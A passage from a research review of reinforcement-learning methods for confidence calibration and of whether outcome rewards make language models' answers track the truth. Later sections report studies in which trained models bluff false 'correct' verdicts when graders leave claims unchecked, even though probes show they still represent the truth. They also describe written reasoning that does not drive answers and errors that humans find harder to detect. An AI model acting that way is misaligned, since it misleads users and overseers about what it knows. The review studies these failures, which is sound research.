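The Brier scores support the same conclusion. Using the model's accuracy on each test as the confidence for every answer in that test would give an average score of 0.17, which is better than RLCR's 0.21 and the ordinary model's 0.46. RLCR clearly beats this baseline only on TriviaQA, though the comparison is demanding because the model isn't told how hard each test is.

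Results also depend on the starting model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training. The improvement was smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reached 0.23, compared with 0.36. The headline ECE of 0.03 is the best result among the three models.

### What produces the improvement

A developer could leave the answering model alone and train a second model to judge its answers. Damani and colleagues tried this with another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, which read each question and response and estimated the probability that the answer was right. As the first table shows, the second model nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but was worse at ranking answers on unfamiliar tasks. When they repeated the experiment with maths training, the second model had a better AUROC than RLCR on maths (0.78 against 0.67) but a worse ECE on other tasks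 (0.33 against 0.25). Running two large models also takes more compute.

The written analysis of uncertainty improves calibration, but the reward matters more. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. Its HotpotQA responses also shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the ordinary model to write a similar analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets.

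The researchers tested whether the analyses contained useful information by training classifiers of three sizes to predict correctness from responses with or without them. The analyses helped the classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but made little difference to the one with 7 billion, which could apparently get the same information from the solution itself.

In the maths experiment, the model's analyses were generic and seldom mentioned particular steps. The researchers therefore had DeepSeek-R1 write critiques of 500 of the base model's solutions, and fine-tuned the model on these before starting RLCR. This warm-up lowered ECE from 0.10 to 0.08 on maths and from 0.25 to 0.18 on five other datasets, but accuracy on those five datasets fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

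The model had forgotten less than this drop in accuracy suggests. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, presumably a habit from maths training. Adding a line to the prompt warning it not to do this on non-maths questions brought accuracy back to 49.8%. ECE rose slightly, to 0.21.

Confidence can also help to choose between several attempts at a question. With the HotpotQA-trained model, Damani and colleagues weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. Over seven datasets, this gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote, taking the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability of the generated text. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of one answer helped only slightly, because the analyses usually led to similar percentages.

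### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

RLCR gives the whole response one score, so the calibration reward also affects the reasoning and the answer. Ma and colleagues argue that this harms accuracy because, when a model is overconfident, the gradient for raising its accuracy conflicts with the gradient for lowering its average confidence. Training can lower average confidence by making responses that state high confidence rarer, but those responses are correct more often than the others.

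The proof describes RLCR poorly because it compares average confidence with average accuracy, while RLCR scores each response by its own result. A response with 90% confidence loses 0.01 points if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so the calibration term also favours right answers. It favours wrong answers only when confidence is below 50%, and even then the one point awarded for a correct answer outweighs the difference. RLCR still gives only a weak incentive to improve on hard questions, which could slow learning.

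Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), uses two rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reasoning and answer earn the usual reward of 1 or 0. The penalty on the confidence is its distance from a target halfway between that answer's reward and the share of right answers in its group. GRPO calculates advantages for the two rewards separately and applies each only to its own part of the response.

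In the railway station example, two of eight answers were right, so the group's share is 25%. The confidence target is halfway between that share and the answer's own result, which gives 62.5% for a right answer and 12.5% for a wrong one. The group's share is a steadier signal than a single result, while the individual results help the model learn to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Using only the group's share raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, and using only individual results lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%.

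However, the penalty uses the absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. If two of the eight answers are right and the model can't tell which, its chance of being right is 25%, but it does best to write 12.5% because that is the target for six of the eight answers. If six were right, it would do best to write 87.5% instead of 75%. The paper's theorem that DCPO produces honest confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, so it doesn't cover the reward the paper uses.

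In Ma and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B on five sets of maths problems, DCPO got 60.8% right, about the same as ordinary GRPO (60.4%) and more than RLCR (56.5%). Asking for a confidence may explain part of RLCR's lower accuracy, since the GRPO model also fell to 57.4% when asked for one. DCPO and RLCR were similarly calibrated, with ECEs of 0.128 and 0.139, but DCPO's confidences better separated right answers from wrong ones. On the 2024 AIME, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for RLCR. Results were similar for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Averaged over the five sets, both methods had an ECE of about 0.14, while accuracy was about 65% with DCPO and 60% with RLCR.

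Both teams found that training confidence separately from the model's current answers works badly. Damani and colleagues trained confidence after accuracy training had finished and got an AUROC of 0.53. When Ma and colleagues tried their version, accuracy fell to 56.3% and ECE rose to 0.223. DCPO separates the two rewards but still trains answers and confidence at the same time.

### Reading confidence without writing a number

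*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the written confidence score is itself a problem. A model samples the score like any other text, so it may write 0.8 on one attempt and 0.9 on the next for the same answer. Models also tend to reuse a few values. Across the whole maths evaluation, the RLCR model wrote only 15 different values, and it often gave right and wrong answers the same one.

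Their method, CREDO, works in five steps:

1. The model writes its answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a marker where the confidence belongs.
2. At that point, the software reads the probabilities of two special tokens that stand for high and low confidence. The probability of "high", divided by the sum of the two, is the model's confidence.
3. The training target is halfway between the answer's own result and the group's share of right answers, as in DCPO, but the penalty is the squared error.
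4. Because the confidence is a calculation and not a random draw, the software can work out exactly how each parameter affects the error and adjust it directly. The answer and the analysis still learn from separate rewards.
5. Surprising results count for more when the model learns to answer. A right answer with 10% confidence, for example, has a larger effect than a right answer with 90%.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each method on maths or on code, and averaged the results over three runs.

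| Training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Code accuracy | Code ECE | Code AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.78 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.75 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.83 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.82 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.85 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.78 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.93 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.85 |

CREDO had the best average on every measure. Among the half of the maths answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with GRPO.

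The comparison also independently confirms that RLCR loses some accuracy and that DCPO avoids most of that loss. But it contradicts Ma and colleagues on calibration, since DCPO's ECE on maths was worse than RLCR's and even GRPO's. The cause may be DCPO's absolute-error penalty, which encourages confidences close to 0 or 100%. If nearly all the code-trained DCPO model's stated confidences were that extreme, it would explain why its ECE and Brier score were almost the same on every code test. However, Ma and colleagues saw a wide spread of confidence values in their own experiment.

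In a single run on maths, a simpler method achieved most of CREDO's calibration without training confidence and answers together. It added a small predictor of correctness to an ordinary GRPO model, without letting the predictor influence the answers, and had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO. The gap was wider on code, at 0.125 against 0.052. CREDO's larger advantage on maths was in accuracy, at 75.3% against 70.2%. Without the extra weight on surprising results, CREDO's accuracy on maths fell to 72.1%.

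### A second number for the reasoning

In *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), the model writes two percentages after answering instead of one, giving how confident it is in its reasoning and how confident it is in its answer. The reward is RLCR's score minus a further penalty. This penalty is 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

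The model is meant to state high confidence in an answer only when it also states high confidence in its reasoning. But the reward doesn't check the reasoning, so the second confidence figure is really another estimate of whether the answer is right. The penalty also gives the model a reason to slightly understate its confidence. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning.

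This small push towards caution seems to help models that are too confident. After maths training with Qwen2.5-7B, ECE on six unfamiliar datasets was 0.50 with ordinary training, 0.20 with RLCR and 0.16 with RL-ARC. Accuracy was 47.6%, 46.0% and 47.3% respectively. RL-ARC also had a lower ECE than RLCR with Qwen3-8B and with a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Penalising only the wrong answers gave the lowest ECE on unfamiliar tasks, 0.15, suggesting that most of the calibration gain comes from discouraging high stated confidence.

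A control experiment by Lee and Lee supports this. They randomly shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B model's percentages among its answers, so that the percentages no longer carried information about individual questions. On the unfamiliar datasets, ECE rose only from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. The difference shows, as they argue, that the model does more than lower its confidence uniformly. But the shuffled percentages still achieve about nine tenths of the reduction in ECE relative to ordinary training, and they score slightly better than RLCR's unshuffled ones. The model's AUROC on these datasets is only 0.54, so its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

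### What carries over to new tasks

The table gathers the ECE figures for tasks outside the training domain.

| Model, training and new tasks | Ordinary training | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA to six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 | |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA to six other datasets | 0.29 | 0.17 | |
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, maths to five other datasets | 0.49 | 0.25 | |
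| Fan and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, maths to code | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.14 (CREDO) |
| Fan and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, code to maths | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 (CREDO) |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen2.5-7B, maths to six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.16 (RL-ARC) |
| Lee and Lee: Qwen3-8B, maths to six other datasets | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.17 (RL-ARC) |

Three research groups thus found that RLCR reduces the error on new tasks, and two found that the error can fall further. CREDO's figures come from transfer between maths and code, where a model can check its answers by reasoning. Recalling obscure facts is the harder test. After maths training with RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B answered 13% of SimpleQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.43, so its average confidence was probably above 50%.

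Calibration depends partly on the training questions. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR's ECE on SimpleQA was 0.54 after training on maths but 0.34 after training on HotpotQA with evidence removed. Training on questions that lack the necessary information may better prepare a model for questions about unknown facts.

Models also remain inconsistent in the confidence they give to different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers the railway station question several times, giving 1887 with 70% confidence and 1889 with 60%. At most one year can be right, so the confidences should total no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues ran this check on three datasets. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals were close to 100%. On the unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded it, though by less than after ordinary training. A user who saw only one answer might find its confidence reasonable.

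All these models are small by current standards, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In Fan and colleagues' maths tests, CREDO's ECE was lower than RLCR's by 0.03 at 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.07 at both 4 and 8 billion. This range of sizes is too narrow to predict results for frontier models, which contain more knowledge and may already have been trained in other ways to express doubt.

The training also relied on questions that called for a short answer or a program that software could test. A biography may contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so a single confidence percentage for the whole text would be of little use, and training would need a grader that could check each claim. LoVeC, a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that Fan and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to train models' stated confidence in long answers.

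Even with short answers, the model learns to predict whether the grader will mark its answer correct. When asked the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas in a HotpotQA question, the RLCR model answered "French" with 40% confidence. The answer key had "Lithuanian-born French", and the grader required an exact match, so it marked the answer wrong.

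## Does rewarding outcomes make a model's answers track the truth?

Outcome rewards train a model to give answers that the grader scores highly, so its answers track the truth only where the grader's scores do. When the reward depends on how real events turned out, models learn to forecast more accurately. But if the grader rewards a claim without checking it, training can lead a model to make that claim whether or not it is true, even while the model's internal activations still distinguish the true cases from the false ones.

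### Following the truth and following the grader

An answer tracks the truth if it would have been different had the truth been different. Accuracy alone doesn't show this. Suppose 90 of 100 programs work and a model calls all 100 correct. It is right 90% of the time, but adding a bug to a working program wouldn't change its answer. A test for tracking has to compare cases where the truth differs, such as a working program and a copy broken by changing one number, and check whether the answer differs too.

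During training, the truth affects the reward only through the grader's judgment, which is usually correct. But an answer key can be wrong or, as with Jacques Sernas's nationality, too narrow. Graders cannot check some claims, and a grader that compares final answers ignores the rest of the response.

Outcome-reward training may succeed because it teaches a model to work out what is true, or only because it teaches the model to give whatever answers the grader scores well. The argument for the first explanation is that right answers to thousands of varied questions have little in common except being right, so a model gets the most reward by working out what is true. That ability should carry over to claims that no grader checks. Both explanations predict better answers wherever the grader is right, so only cases where the grader's scores don't match the truth can distinguish them.

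A model's answer can also differ from what the model represents internally. As a model processes a question, it computes activations, which are lists of numbers used in its later steps. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether a statement is true. If the probe is correct where the model's answer is false, the activations contained the information, but it did not determine the answer.

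### Rewards from real events

Questions about the future can be graded without an answer key once the outcome is known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. A second round of experiments added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

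The model trained on each question only once, in chronological order. Repeating questions caused severe overfitting, because the model learned the outcomes instead of how to forecast. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question was settled. The researchers also used another model to find and remove questions whose headlines gave away later events.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
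|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| After training with a modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward, closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The ReMax forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of o1, which is probably a much larger model. For reference, always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25.

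The forecasts also contained some information that the market prices lacked. In a simulation, the researchers placed one bet on each question where the model's forecast differed from the market price. The ReMax model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

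In this experiment the event determines both the correct answer and the reward, so the result fits either reading. It does show that outcome rewards work outside maths and code, on questions where a model can't derive the answer and even a good forecast often looks wrong afterwards. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a forecast against a single noisy outcome can produce reasoning that merely rationalises the outcome.

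The model also had to rely on the headlines in its prompt. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this kind of training doesn't improve how a model gathers information. The newer *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains an agent to search for its own evidence on Polymarket questions, again with a Brier reward. It keeps only questions the market priced between 10% and 90%, so the answer is still in doubt when the agent makes its forecast.

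### How GRPO can turn honest forecasts into extreme ones

Even when honest forecasts earn the highest expected reward, training may not produce them. When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. When the researchers stopped dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some responses mixed Chinese with English or turned into gibberish. They added penalties for such text in the larger training run.

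An example shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a group contains two forecasts, the correct 70% and an exaggerated 90%. The reward is the negative squared error.

| | Reward for 70% | Reward for 90% | Advantage of 90%, no division | Advantage of 90%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70% of the time) | −0.09 | −0.01 | +0.04 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen (30% of the time) | −0.49 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −1 |
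| Average | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.02 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the exaggerated forecast has a negative average advantage because its small gains when the event happens don't make up for its large losses when it doesn't. Training therefore makes that forecast rarer. The division makes every gain and loss the same size. The exaggerated forecast then has a positive average advantage because it gains more often than it loses. The same arithmetic would favor a forecast of 99% over one of 90%.

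*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that larger groups have the same problem. If a model's forecasts are spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the division does little harm. But once they cluster around 70%, the rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. The division therefore shrinks the losses from overconfidence more than the gains. As the forecasts become more extreme, the distortion grows and pushes them further.

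To test this, they first simulated 10,000 events in 20 categories, giving each category a fixed chance that its events would happen, and trained a minimal model that only picks a probability for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real experiments in which biologists reduced the activity of one gene and measured the effect on others. Both models were trained with the log score as the reward. Here, AUROC measures how often a model gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, and accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

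| Algorithm | Simulated events: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in its group and, unlike standard GRPO, doesn't divide the result by the group's standard deviation. On the simulated events, standard GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, whichever was closer to the true chance. The true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the forecasts were off by about 0.24 on average, which is the ECE in the table.

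The accuracy columns are almost constant, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem. The gap on the gene experiments is probably somewhat inflated, because Bereket and Leskovec tested the GRPO model at the same late stage as the other models, even though its score on held-out data had begun to fall much earlier.

Overconfidence after reinforcement learning may come from the algorithm rather than the reward, because a model trained with standard GRPO can learn to exaggerate its confidence even when the reward favours honesty.

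### Questions with several good answers

A feverish patient who coughs up blood may have tuberculosis, pneumonia or bronchitis. A binary reward favours always giving the most likely diagnosis, which hides the others. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward was the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences.

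This model was compared with one trained to give a single answer and its confidence in that answer, which was run three times per question. The diagnosis test lists several acceptable conditions for each patient. Each HotpotQA question has one right answer, but one or both of the documents needed to find it are missing. On the coding test, a set of programs counts as more varied if they differ in structure.

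| Test | Training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer right | ECE of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, documents missing | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Coding | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

On the diagnosis test, the model with the new training found more of the acceptable conditions, but its first answer was right less often. The single-answer model, when prompted to list three diagnoses, averaged only 0.49 correct ones per set. One response with three answers also used fewer tokens than three separate responses, 510 against 1,378 for diagnosis.

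The model's confidence on HotpotQA became less well calibrated. The right answer was among its three answers only about 27% of the time, so the three confidences should have added up to about 27% on average. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make them add up to 100%, as though one of its answers had to be right. The calibration error for these totals was 0.44, so if they were consistently too high, they averaged about 71%. The reward favoured lower totals, but the model didn't produce them often enough during training to learn this.

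### Paying for a claim that no one checks

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) most clearly separates whether an answer is true from how a grader scores it. It starts from the familiar fact that a test can show a program is wrong but can't show it is right. Suppose a model has to judge whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input that makes the function fail, and a computer can check this, but if it answers "correct", there is nothing to check.

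Their reward pays b for "correct" on any program, r for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and 0 for "buggy" with an invalid one. On a buggy program, the false answer "correct" therefore earns b for certain. The true answer earns r only when the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, the true answer earns pr on average, and it is the better choice when

pr / b > 1

This is C. K. Chow's threshold rule again, but here the safe option is a falsehood instead of an abstention.

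Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments use a logic task in place of code. The model gets facts, rules and a goal, and answers whether the goal follows. For example, if the facts are p1 and p2, and the rules are that p1 and p2 together give p3 and that p3 gives p4, then the goal p4 follows. If the last rule requires p6 instead of p3, p4 doesn't follow. To support the answer "doesn't follow", the model must list everything that does follow, with reasons. The grader checks this list, which is called the certificate. The answer "follows" earns a reward of 1 with a valid proof and b without one. Bottman and Oblomkov define honesty as how often the model answers "doesn't follow" when the goal doesn't follow.

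The researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims. A grader could have checked both answers on the logic task, and on the code task it could have run the hidden tests that expose each bug. Without these checks, every buggy program stood in for one whose bug the tests miss. When the researchers rewarded only valid proofs and certificates, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. Their results are therefore only about outcome rewards that leave such gaps in checking.

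### Real checking against random pay

In a control experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a random draw. When a goal didn't follow, the model's honest answer earned r with a probability equal to the fraction of the original model's certificates that were valid. The check and the draw give the same expected reward at the start of training, but only the check's expected reward increases as the certificates improve.

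The main model had 3 billion parameters and, before this training, produced valid certificates 77% of the time (p = 0.77). With b at 0.6 and r at 0.737, pr / b is 0.95, so the false answer starts with a slight advantage. Honesty began at about 99% and fell in every run. After 160 steps, it had recovered to between 68% and 85% in the four runs with real checking, but was at 1% or below in all four lottery runs.

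The checked runs recovered because the model got better at writing certificates. The share of valid certificates rose from 77% to about 87%, and nearly all of that rise came from improvement, since the model kept attempting problems of about the usual difficulty. The rise lifted the ratio above 1 before the honest answers disappeared. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the model's improvement and the loss of honest answers. At a ratio of 0.80, the checked runs collapsed too, and at 0.93 one of two survived.

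When the reward ratio was raised to 1.07, the lottery run ended 87% honest, and at 3.0 it ended 100% honest, although no one was checking the certificates. The share of valid certificates stayed near 77% in both. The model's verdicts depended on the reward, while the quality of its certificates depended on whether the grader checked them. This favours the view that outcome rewards make a model's answers track its grader, but good checking also made the model better at establishing the truth.

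The same threshold applies to abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with penalties for wrong answers and a reward of zero for "I don't know". The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, which puts the break-even penalty at 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3. At 1.25 times that penalty, it kept answering 94% of problems because its accuracy improved soon enough to make answering worthwhile. At four times the break-even penalty, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

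### How one kind of example pulls on another

The simple rule leaves out the programs that really are correct. Training rightly pushes the model towards answering "correct" on those, and some of this push carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore add a correction, κ. A training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r / b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

Here p̃ is the rate of valid counterexamples, with more weight on programs where the model still gives both verdicts. W_t measures how mixed the model's verdicts are on buggy programs, and W_o how mixed they are on correct ones. The gap c is how much more reward the right verdict gets than the wrong one on a correct program, and s is how strongly a training step on correct programs shifts the verdict on buggy ones, compared with a step on buggy programs.

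For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, c equals b, s is 0.89 and W_o / W_t is 1.04, so κ starts at about 0.92. Honesty therefore rises from the start only if the left side exceeds 1.92. As the model becomes more consistent in labeling correct programs "correct", W_o shrinks, which lowers κ, so honesty can fall at first and recover later. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model labeled buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100.

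Conversely, if the reward for answering "buggy" is too high, the model starts to call correct programs buggy. The last column below is the first figure minus the second. Assuming every response gives a verdict, this difference is a simple measure of how much the verdict depends on the truth.

| Training of the coding model | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called buggy | Difference |
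|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 20% | 46 points |
| pr / b = 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| pr / b = 1.25 | 39% | 3% | 36 points |
| pr / b = 2 | 74% | 21% | 53 points |
| pr / b = 3 | 93% | 55% | 38 points |
| pr / b = 1.25, buggy programs only | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

In the last row, the model catches every bug because it calls every program buggy, so its verdict doesn't help tell buggy programs from correct ones. At a ratio of 3, it calls about half of the correct programs buggy, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, does the same for 48% of them. Even the best setting improves tracking only a little. The coding model gains 7 points at a ratio of 2, and Phi gains 5. With one run each on 337 buggy and 337 correct programs, gains of this size could be due to chance.

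To avoid both failures, a developer can start with a high reward for checked answers and cut it later. On the logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the main model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then 100 more at 0.95. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% after the cut, whereas it fell in runs that used 0.95 from the start.

All their models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and most settings have only one or two runs. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They calculate that dividing by it would move the threshold on the logic task to a ratio of about 0.77, but they didn't train a model to check.

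### What the model still represents after honesty collapses

Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the main model before reinforcement learning, using its activations at the end of each logic problem, before it had written anything. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. These models answered that almost every goal followed, but the probe still ranked the goals that did follow above those that didn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

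The models' answers had therefore stopped tracking the truth while their activations still did, so Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapse as bluffing rather than a loss of ability. But the activations had also changed. With its original cut-off, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of the goals that didn't follow as following, much as the models did in their answers. A working probe also shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. On a harder version of the task, where the original probe was less accurate, its AUROC after a collapse was between 0.90 and 0.95.

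This result only partly supports the optimistic reading. The model kept its knowledge of the facts despite the gap in the grader, so a better reward might bring honest answers back, as happened in the checked runs that recovered. But a user sees only the answer, not what the model knows. Ordinary training may have similar gaps, because a grader that tests a finished program doesn't check the model's claims about its work, such as "I searched exhaustively".

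### Reasoning that the reward does not score

People often read a model's written reasoning to judge whether its answer is sound, but the usual reward doesn't depend on that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of the reasoning before and after outcome-reward training.

- Causal importance is how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its eventual answer with the probability after the full reasoning. A score near 0 means that the answer was settled before the reasoning began.
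- Sufficiency is whether the reasoning points to an answer by itself. They deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Training Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, for instance, the reasoning came to include the line equations and the calculation of where the lines cross. On a task about flipping and cropping grids of numbers, the reasoning shrank to vague plans while the answers improved.

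If the reasoning didn't contribute to the answers, a model should learn such tasks just as well without it. Yu and colleagues trained copies of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that reasoned were about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

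An answer can track the truth even if the reasoning printed above it played no part in producing it, so the answers may be right despite low scores for the reasoning. These scores mean that the reward improved what it measured but did not control the rest. The right-or-wrong reward in Gui and colleagues' experiments likewise did little to improve the reasoning.

The fault is easy to reduce. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy also rose. Adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward also improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. Rewarding sufficiency could encourage a model to copy the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the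 researchers removed any restatement of the question before scoring.

### Errors that people struggle to notice

A more accurate model can still be harder to check if its remaining errors are subtle. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, using models that answer questions about images. Five volunteers judged each claim about a picture, with a limit of 20 seconds per claim. For a picture of a boat under clouds, 80% of people rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden. The researchers call a false claim obvious if at least 80% of people catch it, and elusive if at most 40% do or if people catch it only slowly.

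After LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and a reward for correct answers, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 80.6% on questions about obvious errors and from 32.7% to 56.8% on questions about elusive ones. Ten people then looked at 100 false sentences from the model's image descriptions before training and 100 from after, without knowing which were which. They detected 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of the trained model's.

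Training removed 58% of the wrong answers about obvious errors and 36% of those about elusive ones, so a larger share of the remaining wrong answers was hard to spot. This can happen without the model learning to hide anything. The study is also small, and its prompt told the models to make bold guesses about blurry details, which produced more errors than normal use would.

Whether a user believes more falsehoods after training depends on how many errors it removes. On the question set, the share of wrong answers fell from 39% to 23%. If people missed 30% of those errors before training and 40% after, undetected errors would fall from about 12 per 100 questions to 9. But on CHAIR, a separate test that checks image descriptions for objects that aren't in the image, the trained model scored 28.8%, barely better than the original's 29.6%. With the same miss rates, undetected errors there would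 rise from about 9 to 12 per 100.

Pang and colleagues also tried a reward with a larger penalty for errors on questions that people find hard to check. Accuracy on elusive errors rose further, to 65.1%, and people detected 77% of the false sentences. Like several other teams, they had to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. The method depends on knowing in advance which errors people miss, and they needed 65 volunteers to identify those errors for 2,728 questions.
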